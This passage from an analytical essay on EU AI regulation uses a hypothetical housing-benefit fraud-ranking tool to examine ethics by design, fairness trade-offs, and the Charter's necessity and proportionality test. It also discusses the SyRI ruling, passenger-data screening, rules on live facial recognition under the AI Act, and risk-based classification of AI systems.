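Suppose a city wants software that ranks housing benefit claims by the likelihood of fraud, so that its inspectors can check the most suspicious claims first. Eguiluz and colleagues note that in 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because it lacked transparency.

The developers first compare the city's objective with the six principles. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the city may also want the software to suspend payments to the highest-ranked claimants. That would conflict with human agency, because Dainow and Brey require human oversight and a chance of redress for decisions that significantly affect individuals. So the objective changes, and the software will only suggest which claims an inspector should check first. The developers should also ask claimants and welfare advisers what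 might go wrong, and consider how the city might later misuse the ranking.

The developers then set the requirements. Dainow and Brey say that a system for approving loans must be able to explain each decision, whereas one that manages appointments can be less transparent. A fraud ranking is much closer to the loan system, so the developers may choose a simpler model over a slightly more accurate deep learning model that nobody can interpret. They also plan an ethical risk assessment and decide who will be responsible for each later task.

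In high-level design, the developers add features that the ranking does not need. The software records which facts raised a claim's position, so an inspector can see them and a claimant can dispute them. Inspectors can override the ranking. The developers also add logs for an outside auditor, a way for staff and claimants to report errors, and a procedure for telling claimants that the city uses the software.

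The data are probably the most difficult part. Dainow and Brey tell developers to assume that any data are biased, skewed or incomplete until they have shown otherwise. The city's records list only the frauds that inspectors found. If inspectors concentrated on one district, most of the recorded frauds will come from there, and the software will rank claims from that district higher. The developers need to test for this, correct it and document the correction. They should also leave out any personal data that the ranking does not need.

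While building software that ranks claims by suspected fraud, developers can change one fact about a claimant, such as nationality, and see whether the claim moves up the list. They also have to protect the ranking as carefully as the data the claimant supplied, because a suspicion of fraud is new personal information about that claimant.

Finally, the developers test the whole system. They check what inspectors think a high ranking means, because an inspector might mistake it for proof of guilt. If the software fails an ethical requirement, they treat the failure as seriously as any other bug and keep working until the software meets the requirement.

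If the city buys finished software, it is still responsible for the ethics of the system it uses. In separate advice on "ethics of use", Dainow and Brey recommend choosing a supplier that follows ethics by design where possible, asking for its documentation, and monitoring the system once it is in use.

### What developers and users consider in practice

The best evidence on how people build and use such systems in the EU comes from two interview studies by its Agency for Fundamental Rights. One, *Getting the Future Right* (2020), is based on interviews with 91 public officials and company employees in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, and with ten experts, about AI in social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising.

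All the officials and employees knew about data protection, and most realised that AI could discriminate, but many were unsure what these rights meant in practice. Few knew much about other rights. Many organisations had carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires, but their other advance assessments of systems dealt mainly with technical questions.

The second study is the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers conducted 38 interviews about asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Of these, 26 were with people whose organisations developed or used AI and 12 were with experts. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views in interviews or small groups.

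None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They tended to think of privacy and discrimination and to miss the right most closely connected with their own field:

- In education, nobody mentioned the right to education.
- In employment, nobody mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation.
- In law enforcement, nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence.
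- In public benefits, nobody mentioned the right to social security, although one developer did mention that people might lose income.

Of the eight developers and users in public benefits, five raised bias without prompting and five raised privacy or data protection. For the fraud ranking, such people might well test whether the software treats ethnic groups equally but never ask how a family will pay the rent if the city wrongly stops its benefit.

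Some interviews show that awareness does not always lead to change. A company that used AI in recruitment had measured bias by sex and age but adopted no new policy as a result. One developer had not written internal guidelines on fundamental rights because too few customers were interested. A user of software that assesses prisoners said two audits had found no bias, while an outside expert said the software seemed to systematically assign higher risk to Roma prisoners.

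In one example, ethics by design worked much as intended. A developer of software that assesses children's reading collected its own data, with more from under-represented groups, and called this "equity by design". It added that many companies use existing datasets because they are cheaper and quicker.

The agency sees a positive trend since 2020 in awareness of discrimination, though not necessarily in what organisations do about it. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the two studies only partly overlapped in the countries and fields they covered, and neither sample was representative. Both studies found that developers overlook many rights, so the evidence for that is stronger. Many participants in the second study were waiting for guidance on the AI Act, whose duties to assess risks to fundamental rights did not yet apply.

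Neither study tested whether ethics by design leads to better systems. Brey and Dainow argue for their method mainly from its structure and do not compare systems built with and without it.

### Principles with more than one specification

Critics say that a principle like fairness cannot become a technical requirement until someone decides what it means, and that people reasonably disagree about this. The fraud ranking illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the city has 1,000 claimants who rent from private landlords and 1,000 who rent from housing associations. One hundred of the private tenants and 50 of the housing association tenants have made fraudulent claims. The software flags 80 per cent of the frauds in each group, and half of the claims it flags in each group are fraudulent. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

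But the software also flags 80 of the 900 honest private tenants (8.9 per cent) and 40 of the 950 honest housing-association tenants (4.2 per cent), so an honest private tenant is about twice as likely to face an investigation. Better programming cannot make all three measures equal, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. If fraud is more common in one group, and the software finds the same share of frauds in both groups and its flags are right equally often, it will flag honest people at different rates unless it never flags an honest person.

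Brey and Dainow reply that their requirements are deliberately general because no one can anticipate every application of AI, and that each organisation has to work out what a value means for its own system. In response to the related complaint that they chose the values in advance, they say that there is broad international agreement on the six and that developers may add others. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but the agreement is on the names of the values and does not help the city choose between measures of fairness. The method can, however, make the developers notice that they have a choice and write down what they chose.

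Developers may also find that the method takes too long. Brey and Dainow point out that a project can take several person-years, and say that even half a percent of that time could amount to weeks or months. This is optimistic, because half a percent of five person-years is about five and a half working days, or roughly forty minutes for each of the 63 tasks. Not every task applies to every project, but a proper test for bias takes much longer than forty minutes.

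### Harm that comes from use

The Commission conceded in the White Paper that systems that continue to learn while in operation can cause harm that does not come from a flaw in their original design. If nobody could have anticipated or prevented an outcome at the design phase, it wrote, the risk comes from the practical effects of the patterns the system finds in data.

Even software that never changes can do more or less harm depending on how people use it. One city might use the fraud ranking to decide whom to telephone with a question. Another might suspend every claim near the top until an inspector is free, which could take weeks, and an honest family may fall behind with the rent while it waits.

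Brey and Dainow accept the point, which is why they wrote separate advice on use. The AI4People Institute's later version of ethics by design includes a phase of monitoring after release. Design can also make some misuse harder. For instance, the developers could show inspectors only a few claims at a time and leave out any function for suspending payments. But the developers cannot stop a city from suspending payments by hand, and a rule about the use of such software would work better there than a rule about its design.

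### Engineers and political decisions

How many honest claimants a city may investigate to catch one fraud is a political question. Elected councillors could debate it in public, and voters could hold them responsible. If a developer settles it by choosing a threshold in the code, few people will know that anyone made a decision.

This problem exists with or without ethics by design, since someone has to choose a threshold. The method may even reduce it, because developers are supposed to consult the people affected and record their own decisions on ethical questions. Dainow and Brey also say that AI should not autonomously decide fundamental political issues that people normally settle by collective deliberation. But that requirement applies to the software, not to the people who write it, and developers need only consult outsiders "whenever possible and relevant". For a public body, it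 would be safer to have the council set the acceptable error rate before the developers start work.

### Checking the developers' work

A duty to design ethically means little if nobody inspects the design. Developers fill in the checklist at the end of the Horizon Europe guidance themselves, answering "yes" or "no" to each item, with space to explain how they will reduce the risk. They may be sincere and still get it wrong, like the people who worked on public benefits and did not think of the right to social security.

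The method makes inspection easier because it leaves logs, records of decisions and test results for an auditor to examine. But an auditor needs a legal right to see them. The Irish regulator could act against Meta because Article 25 is part of a law that gives regulators powers to investigate and impose fines, whereas the Horizon Europe guidance created no such powers.

In the recitals to its 2020 resolution, the European Parliament said that ethical principles are effective only where they are also part of the law and someone is responsible for monitoring compliance. Its draft regulation therefore included national supervisory authorities and a certificate of ethical compliance.

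The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights similarly concluded from its interviews that self-assessment is useful only in combination with oversight by independent bodies that have enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights. In 2024 it had found that some data protection authorities, which the AI Act gives new duties, already lacked the resources they needed.

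## When an AI use that limits rights is necessary and proportionate

A well-designed system may still be one that nobody should use. Even if the developers of the housing benefit tool tested it for bias, explained every ranking and kept perfect logs, the city would still be searching the records of thousands of families who have done nothing wrong. A public authority that limits people's rights in this way has to justify it under the test in Article 52(1) of the Charter.

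The necessity and proportionality test applies to rights that the law allows authorities to limit, such as privacy, and not to absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured.

### The test in Article 52(1)

Under Article 52(1), a law must provide for any limitation and must respect the essence of the right. Limitations are allowed "only if they are necessary and genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or protect the rights of others, and they must be proportionate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published two manuals for lawmakers on applying these words to privacy and data protection. The EDPS's *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) covers necessity, and guidelines from the EDPS (2019) cover proportionality. Together they lead to six questions:

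1. Basis in law: does a law that people can find and understand allow the measure?
2. Essence: does the right keep its core, so that people can still exercise it?
3. Legitimate aim: does the measure serve a real and specific public interest, or protect other people's rights?
4. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that aim?
5. Necessity: would anything less intrusive work about as well?
6. Balance: do the benefits justify the harm to rights?

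The order matters because a measure that fails one question should go no further. If a law destroys the essence of a right, for example, there is no need to ask how useful it is. In 2015 the Court of Justice found that laws giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications destroy the essence of the right to privacy. A year earlier it had found that a scheme for storing data about communications, but not their content, left that essence intact. It still struck down the scheme because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

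Suitability is partly a scientific question. In 2018, in the case of a man seeking asylum in Hungary, the Court held that a psychologist's report on an applicant's sexual orientation could be suitable only if its methods were sufficiently reliable by international scientific standards. A border agency that wanted to detect lies from travellers' faces would also need sufficiently reliable methods, however important its aim.

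Necessity requires a comparison with alternatives. The EU once published online the names of everyone who received farm subsidies, with the amounts. The Court objected that the legislators had not considered milder options, such as naming only people who received large or frequent payments. According to the EDPS, convenience and low cost do not make a measure necessary, and its supporters need verifiable evidence that existing measures and milder alternatives would fail. The city would have to compare the housing benefit tool with, say, random checks or better use of the information claimants already provide.

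A measure can pass all these stages and still fail the balancing test, because even the least intrusive way of catching petty fraud may be too intrusive for such a minor offence. But a fairly minor offence can justify a fairly minor intrusion. Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone wanted to know who owned the SIM cards used in the phone over 12 days, and the Court allowed such access because the intrusion was limited.

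In practice, the tests of necessity and proportionality overlap. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of whether a surveillance power should cover all crimes or only serious ones, which is a question of both. If a measure fails the proportionality test, its drafters may add safeguards and assess it again. A short EDPS guide (2020) suggests collecting less data, setting an expiry date or arranging special oversight.

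### Proportionality as an ethical principle

The 2019 ethics guidelines include a weaker version of this test in their fairness principle. Under the guidelines, practitioners should respect "proportionality between means and ends" and balance competing interests carefully. A footnote adds that they should take no more data than strictly necessary and, when several measures are available, choose the one least harmful to fundamental rights and ethical norms.

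This resembles the legal test but lacks most of what makes that test demanding. The guidelines do not require a basis in law, set the order in which questions must be answered or assign the burden of proof. The footnote also allows a company to weigh its own interest in confidentiality against the rights of users. As with the guidelines' procedure for trade-offs, the company makes the judgement itself, so nobody else has to ask whether it looked for alternatives.

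Karliuk (2023), in *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, tries to make proportionality more rigorous as an ethical principle. Because lists of AI principles rarely say which should prevail when they conflict, he proposes tests of necessity, desirability and suitability. Developers would have to meet these tests to justify using a particular AI method, and the tests could also apply to whether they should use AI for that purpose at all. He also counts environmental effects, so a developer might have to justify using a very large model where a small one would do, even if both treated people's data in the same way.

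Karliuk argues that some apparent conflicts between principles are false dichotomies. This seems right, and looking for alternatives is a good way to find them. For example, a city that thinks it must choose between privacy and catching fraud may find that a model using half the data works equally well. But "desirability" leaves open whose wishes count, and his proposal is still a voluntary principle.

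The European Parliament's 2020 draft regulation included a necessity test in Article 9, on bias and discrimination in high-risk systems. Article 9(2) would allow people to be treated differently only for an "objective, reasonable and legitimate aim" that was proportionate and necessary, with no alternative that interfered less with equal treatment. A recital lists acceptable aims, including public safety, health, crime prevention and real job requirements.

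This would have bound private companies as well as public authorities, and it covered grounds including economic status, education and criminal record. The applicants from poor districts whom the equality directives did not protect might therefore have had a claim. Parliament also preserved existing discrimination law, so a company could not have used Article 9(2) to justify treatment already illegal under that law.

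### SyRI: a welfare system that failed the test

The Hague District Court (2020) ruled against SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch system that was used to look for welfare fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. According to the judgment, two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project, often in a single neighbourhood. They could supply data from 17 categories, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits.

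An agency replaced the names with codes and checked the data against a "risk model", a set of indicators of possible fraud. It restored the names of people the model had flagged and sent their data to the ministry, whose analysts decided who deserved investigation. The minister then issued a "risk report" on each of those people, which could stay on a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell them about the report.

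Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, rather than Article 52(1) of the Charter. The two tests are similar, although the Article 8 test has no separate question about the essence of the right. The court drew on the Charter and the GDPR to interpret Article 8.

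At first, the court sided with the state. It left open whether the legislation was clear enough to provide a proper legal basis, but accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that there was a "pressing social need", citing €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It rejected the claimants' argument that SyRI's projects had produced no results. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this part of the ruling "somewhat disappointing". Large losses from fraud show a need to act, but they are poor evidence that SyRI detected any.

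SyRI failed the balancing test mainly because the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The state told the court that SyRI merely compared existing records using a simple decision tree, but the court said it could not check this. It was willing to assume that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, although the legislation would have permitted it.

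The people affected knew even less than the court. They did not know whether SyRI had processed their data, which data it had used or what counted as suspicious. The court found that a risk report had a significant effect on someone's private life even if no investigation followed. It also saw a danger that the model would link fraud to poverty or a migration background, and nobody outside the government could rule this out.

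On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court declared that the main provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court agreed with the government that the state should use new technology against fraud, and condemned the legislation only "in its current form". A more open system that used less data and had independent checks might have passed. The ruling still requires a government to show that its system strikes a fair balance, which it can hardly do while keeping the system secret from everyone who might disagree.

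### Automated screening of air passengers

Two years later, the Court of Justice applied Article 52(1) itself to automated profiling. An EU directive of 2016 requires airlines to send national authorities their passenger name records (PNR), which include names, itineraries and payment details. To fight terrorism and serious crime, the authorities automatically compare these records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. The directive covers flights into and out of the EU, and member states may extend it to flights within the EU. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

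In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 turned out on human review to be false matches. The Court considered this number "fairly substantial" but still held that the system was suitable, because it helped to achieve its aim and officials checked each match before acting on it. The suitability test is therefore easy to meet, at least where a human corrects the errors.

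The Court upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly enough to comply with the Charter. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the powers had to stay within what was strictly necessary. Member states could screen all flights within the EU only if they faced a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise, they could screen only particular routes or airports where there was reason to do so. The crimes had to have an objective, even if indirect, link with air travel. Authorities could keep everyone's data for six months, but after that only the data of passengers with some objective connection to terrorism or serious crime.

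The directive also requires the criteria for flagging passengers to be "pre-determined". The Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Its second reason was that such systems can be opaque. If an official cannot work out why the software flagged a passenger, the human review is worthless and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court.

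EU Reporter described this as a ban on machine learning in the system, which is a little too broad, because a model that learns from old data and stays fixed while in use does not change its own criteria. Such a model could still be ruled out for the second reason if nobody can explain its results, so an authority would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

In *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, Haitsma (2023) points out that the Court identified risks of discrimination in human review as well as in the automated processing. An official who gives some nationalities the benefit of the doubt more readily than others can reintroduce a bias that the developers removed. The Court therefore required clear and objective criteria for reviewers too.

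### What accuracy can and cannot settle in live facial recognition

Live facial recognition is the best-known form of remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their physical features with a database. Police use it to compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Unlocking a phone with one's face is different because the phone only checks whether the person is its owner.

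Even a system that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will find nine of the ten wanted people but also flag about 100 others, so only about one alert in twelve will be correct.

This bears on suitability because officers have little reason to believe an alert and may stop paying attention after a morning of false ones. But these figures would probably not make the system unsuitable in law, because the Court of Justice accepted a passenger screening system that was wrong five times out of six. The errors would matter more in the balancing test, which considers whether the hundred people suffer a small harm, such as an officer glancing at a photograph, or a larger one, such as an hour in handcuffs.

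More accurate technology also changes the calculation. The Metropolitan Police in London, outside the EU, reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. At that rate, the station would average only about one false alert every three days. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is too small a sample to prove bias but is a reason to keep checking for it.

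The other objection is that the police scan everyone, and greater accuracy would not change that. Even a perfect system would check the faces of 99,990 people whom the police had no reason to suspect. The EDPS explains that, under EU law, processing personal data limits the right to data protection whether or not it inconveniences anyone.

### From "duly justified" to a prohibition with exceptions

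The EU texts dealt with such systems in increasing detail. The 2019 guidelines called for a "proportionate" use of control techniques and for a clear definition of whether, when and how AI could identify people automatically, but did not supply that definition.

In the White Paper, the European Commission said that remote biometric identification would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector, and could take place only where "duly justified, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards". The Commission presented this condition as a consequence of existing law. The GDPR already prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions, and a separate directive allows the police to use such data only where strictly necessary. The Commission did not name any use that would meet the condition, but promised a European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that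 might justify the technology in public places. An earlier draft, leaked in January 2020, had raised the possibility of a temporary ban of three to five years.

Article 12 of the European Parliament's draft was more specific. It would have allowed only public authorities to use remote biometric identification in public areas, and only for purposes of substantial public interest. They would have had to disclose its use, target it, and limit its objectives, location and duration. A recital defined substantial public interest as protecting people and dealing with national emergencies, and excluded protecting property. A supermarket could not have scanned its customers for known shoplifters. But the article did not list the crimes that would justify a search, nor did it require a judge to approve one.

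Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied to these uses since 2 February 2025, starts from a prohibition. The police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
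- locating or identifying someone suspected of one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must consider how serious the harm would be if they did not use it, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Before using it, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use and be satisfied, on objective evidence, that it is necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

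None of this gives the police the power to use the technology. A member state must pass its own law to grant that power, and it may make the law stricter than the Act or choose not to pass one.

| Text | Who may identify people in public places | Who checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | Not specified | The practitioner |
| White Paper, 2020 | Anyone with a justification under existing law | An assessor of high-risk systems, under the Commission's plans |
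| Parliament's draft, 2020 | Public authorities, for substantial public interests | A national supervisory authority, for systems that count as high-risk |
| AI Act, 2024 | Police in real time, for three purposes; others subject mainly to data protection law | A court or independent authority, for each real-time use by police |

The Act is stricter on the police than Parliament's draft and, in this article, more lenient on everyone else. It exempts national security and sets lighter rules for searching recorded footage. Those rules are among the duties for high-risk systems and take effect later than the prohibition. The difference between live and recorded footage is smaller than it sounds, because a demonstrator may care little whether the police identify them that afternoon or the following week.

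### Frankfurt, Budapest and the Spanish airports

In July 2025, police in the German state of Hesse began using live facial recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main railway station, after the state amended its police law the previous December. With a judge's order, they may use it to look for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people suspected of planning a terrorist attack. The short list of purposes and the decision by someone outside the police are close to what the supporters of Article 5 had in mind.

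In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned public gatherings that break its restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant Budapest Pride. It also allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify participants, who risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Very large crowds marched anyway on 28 June, and the police later said they would not pursue them.

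Attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes listed in the AI Act, so using live facial recognition for this purpose would be illegal. However, the Hungarian system compares still images with a database, and the prohibition covers only "real-time" identification. Civil rights groups argued that the prohibition still applied, because the Act's definition of real time includes short delays to prevent anyone from evading the rule by waiting briefly. If the Charter applies, a simpler objection is that fining peaceful protesters is a weak aim, while identifying everyone in a crowd seriously interferes with privacy and freedom of assembly. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2023, after Russian police used facial recognition to find a man who had demonstrated peacefully and alone on the Moscow metro.

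Other operators are accountable to data protection authorities. In November 2025 the Spanish authority fined Aena, which runs the country's main airports, about €10 million over facial recognition at boarding gates. Although passengers had volunteered for it, the authority found that Aena had not carried out a valid impact assessment, which needed to show that the system was necessary and proportionate.

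### Case-by-case balancing or a ban

Those who favour balancing say that some uses are plainly justified. If someone has abducted a child, and the police search one station for two hours with one face on the watchlist, few people would object to having their face scanned and deleted. A ban would rule this out to prevent worse uses. Balancing allows a judge to approve this search and refuse others. The Commission and most governments took this side in the negotiations on the AI Act.

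Supporters of a ban focus on the people who are not on the watchlist. A judge reviewing one search weighs a serious crime against a brief intrusion and may well approve it. But nobody reviews the combined effect of all the searches, which could make people feel that the police may identify them wherever they go. Some may then stay away from demonstrations, clinics or places of worship. The Hague District Court accepted a related point in the SyRI case, where it found it plausible that poor privacy protection has a chilling effect. Supporters of a ban also fear that cameras and software installed to find abducted children will later be used for other purposes.

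In June 2021 the EDPS and the board of national data protection authorities took the same view as campaigners and jointly called for a general ban on the automated recognition of people in public places. The EDPS had written the manuals on necessity and proportionality, so it is very unlikely to have objected to balancing itself. Parliament's 2020 draft had allowed the technology under conditions, but in June 2023 Parliament voted to prohibit real-time identification in public without exceptions. It gave way in the final negotiations that December.

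Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a statement by a member of the European Parliament who opposed the scheme, welcomed the court's limits on storing passenger data and on black-box algorithms. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), from a network of digital rights groups, regretted that the court had upheld the directive. EDRi has a point. When a measure fails the proportionality test, lawmakers can add safeguards until it passes, so the test tends to allow surveillance under conditions.

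It does not always do so, as the rulings on SyRI and on stored communications data show. A more serious weakness is that courts act late. SyRI's legal basis dated from 2014 and the judgment came in 2020. Six years also passed between the passenger directive and the ruling that narrowed it. Authorities screened people throughout those years. The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring authorisation before each use, but a judge who hears only from the police may rarely refuse.

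A ban has weaknesses too. Someone has to define what it covers, and people then argue over the definition, as they did in Hungary over "real-time". A government willing to ignore conditions might also ignore a ban, but outsiders would find the breach easier to prove. They would only need to show that the police had used the technology, not assess the evidence behind each authorisation.

The proportionality test can in theory support a complete ban, because a legislator can apply it to a whole class of uses and conclude that the good ones are too rare, and the bad ones too hard to stop, to allow any. Whether that conclusion holds for live facial recognition depends largely on facts that nobody has yet, such as how often judges refuse to authorise it and whether the list of permitted purposes grows. The AI Act should provide some of these facts, because it requires national authorities to report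 to the Commission every year on police use of real-time identification, including how many authorisations the police requested and what the courts or independent authorities decided.

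## Proportionality as a limit on the rules themselves

In EU law, proportionality also protects the companies and public bodies that must obey the rules. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) provides that EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". A protocol to the treaties adds that legislators must keep financial and administrative burdens as small as the objective allows. If a one-line notice is enough to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, a law requiring every chatbot operator to apply for a licence would go too far.

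The Court of Justice can annul a law that breaches this rule, but it seldom does. In 2010 it upheld an EU cap on roaming charges that Vodafone and other mobile phone companies had challenged, because it gives legislators wide discretion over economic policy and intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. It was much stricter with the scheme for storing communications data, which limited the privacy of almost everyone in the EU. Article 5(4) therefore matters more in negotiations, where anyone who wants a less burdensome law can appeal to it, than in court.

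### Both meanings applied to one system

The city's software for ranking housing benefit claims raises both kinds of question.

| | Proportionality of a use | Proportionality of legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) of the Charter | Article 5(4) TEU |
| What needs a justification | The city's search of claimants' records | The duties that a law on AI places on the developers and the city |
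| Whom the test protects | The claimants | The developers and the city |
| A milder alternative | Random checks | Voluntary guidance, or fewer records to keep |
| What happens if the test fails | The city must change the system or stop using it | Legislators must lighten the duty, or the Court may annul it |

Suppose a law requires the developers to log the facts that moved each claim up the list. The developers have to pay for this, and may ask whether a cheaper rule would do. A claimant may find the search acceptable only because of the log, since SyRI failed in court largely because nobody outside the government could examine it. If legislators drop the logging duty as disproportionate, the city will find it harder to show that its use of the software is proportionate.

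The division is imperfect because companies also have Charter rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, and can use the Article 52(1) test against a law that restricts them. Still, a politician who calls for "proportionate" AI rules usually means rules that cost less to follow, while a claimant's lawyer who uses the word wants the city to search fewer records.

### Paragraph 4 of Parliament's resolution

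In paragraph 4 of its 2020 resolution, Parliament asks that any legislation on AI "be in line with the principles of necessity and proportionality". This request applies to the legislation itself, as Article 5(4) does, although Parliament used the same two words in Article 9(2) of its draft regulation to protect people from discrimination.

The sentence began as amendment 67 in Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's work, lists it with the date 29 May 2020 in *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*. It also lists the amendment in *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*, so at least two members tabled it. Séjourné, a French liberal, was a shadow rapporteur, which means he followed the text for his political group. Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of the same group, chaired the committee.

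The second half of their version said that "in this respect" the ethical framework should apply to high-risk AI. The European Parliament committee's report of 8 October omitted that half and kept only the general appeal to necessity and proportionality. Hardly anyone could object to that appeal, since the treaty already required both.

The cut also turned the next sentence from a defence of narrow rules into praise for ethics by design. In amendment 68, the two liberals wrote that "such an approach", meaning one confined to high-risk AI, would let companies bring innovative products to market while protecting European values. The committee kept the sentence as the start of paragraph 5 but added that the approach would lead to AI systems with ethical principles built in by design.

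Séjourné and Vázquez Lázara nevertheless got much of what they wanted elsewhere in the text. Paragraph 1 of the resolution describes the framework as applying "in particular" to high-risk technologies. Parliament's draft regulation set out some principles for all AI but reserved most of the detailed duties for high-risk systems, which it listed in an annex. The two members had asked for an exhaustive list of such systems that the Commission could revise every six months. They had also wanted to delete a paragraph under which an impartial outside assessment would decide whether a system was high-risk.

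In the recitals, Parliament also wanted the framework to avoid over-regulation by "only closing existing legal loopholes" and to take a "strictly proportionate approach" to small companies and start-ups. It called for an impact assessment before any further legislative steps.

### The White Paper's two criteria

The liberals' definition of high-risk AI came almost word for word from the White Paper, which the Commission had published three months earlier. There the European Commission had argued that a risk-based approach, which fits the weight of legal duties to the risk that a use poses, would keep the rules effective without placing a disproportionate burden on companies, especially small ones. New duties would in principle apply only to an AI application that met both of these criteria:

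- Risky sector: people use the application in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively.
- Risky use: they use it in a way that is likely to create significant risks, for instance because it could injure someone or have legal effects on them.

In the Commission's example, healthcare may well be a risky sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system will not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. Software that reads the hospital's X-rays would presumably meet both criteria. So would the housing benefit tool, because the Commission included social security in the parts of the public sector it had in mind, and losing a benefit is a serious effect.

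Requiring both criteria gives companies certainty but creates gaps. A letting agency might use software to reject prospective tenants, and a rejection can affect someone's life as much as a decision on benefits. If housing were not on the list of sectors, the new duties would not apply to the agency's software, however harmful it was.

The Commission saw the difficulty and proposed exceptions. AI used for recruitment or affecting workers' rights would always count as high-risk, as would remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission said other uses affecting consumers might be added. These exceptions were sensible, but they covered two of the most widely debated uses of AI, which suggests that the sector was a poor guide to risk.

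### Five levels in Germany and four classes in the AI Act

In October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the German government, had already proposed a more gradual model. It had five levels of regulation for algorithmic systems, depending on how likely and how severe the harm might be. The White Paper mentioned this model but did not adopt it. The AI Act, which has four main classes, came closer to it.

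| German level | Potential for harm | Proposed response | Nearest class in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules | Minimal risk: no specific duties |
| 2 | Some | Transparency, a published risk assessment, checks after release | Transparency risk: people must know about the AI |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before release, where appropriate | High risk: detailed duties before and after release |
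| 4 | Serious | Also continuous supervision, for instance through a live link to the regulator | High risk |
| 5 | Unacceptable | A complete or partial ban | Prohibited practices |

The German experts' levels correspond only loosely to the AI Act's classes. The experts would have required a risk assessment from level 2 upwards, whereas the Act requires little more than disclosure from a company in the transparency class. The Act's classes can also overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also make clear that it is a machine.

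The Act dropped the White Paper's two criteria. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (last updated in October 2026), describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can have a safety function in a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside check. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, essential services and policing. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that depend on what the models can do.

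Article 6(3) still exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Ranking claimants by suspected fraud is almost certainly profiling, so the city's supplier is unlikely to qualify by arguing that its software only prepares the work of human inspectors.

The legal scholar Tobias Mahler described the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, in the title of an article, as lying "between risk management and proportionality". The description also fits the final law. Risk management involves estimating how likely a particular system is to fail and how bad the failure would be, but the legislators mostly classified systems in advance by listing uses. Software that sorts applications for a summer job at one bakery is in the same class as software that sorts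 them for a national employer, though the second could shut out thousands of people. Lists are crude, but a company can use one without statistical expertise, and it is harder for the company to argue that its system isn't covered.

### Whether rights come in degrees of risk

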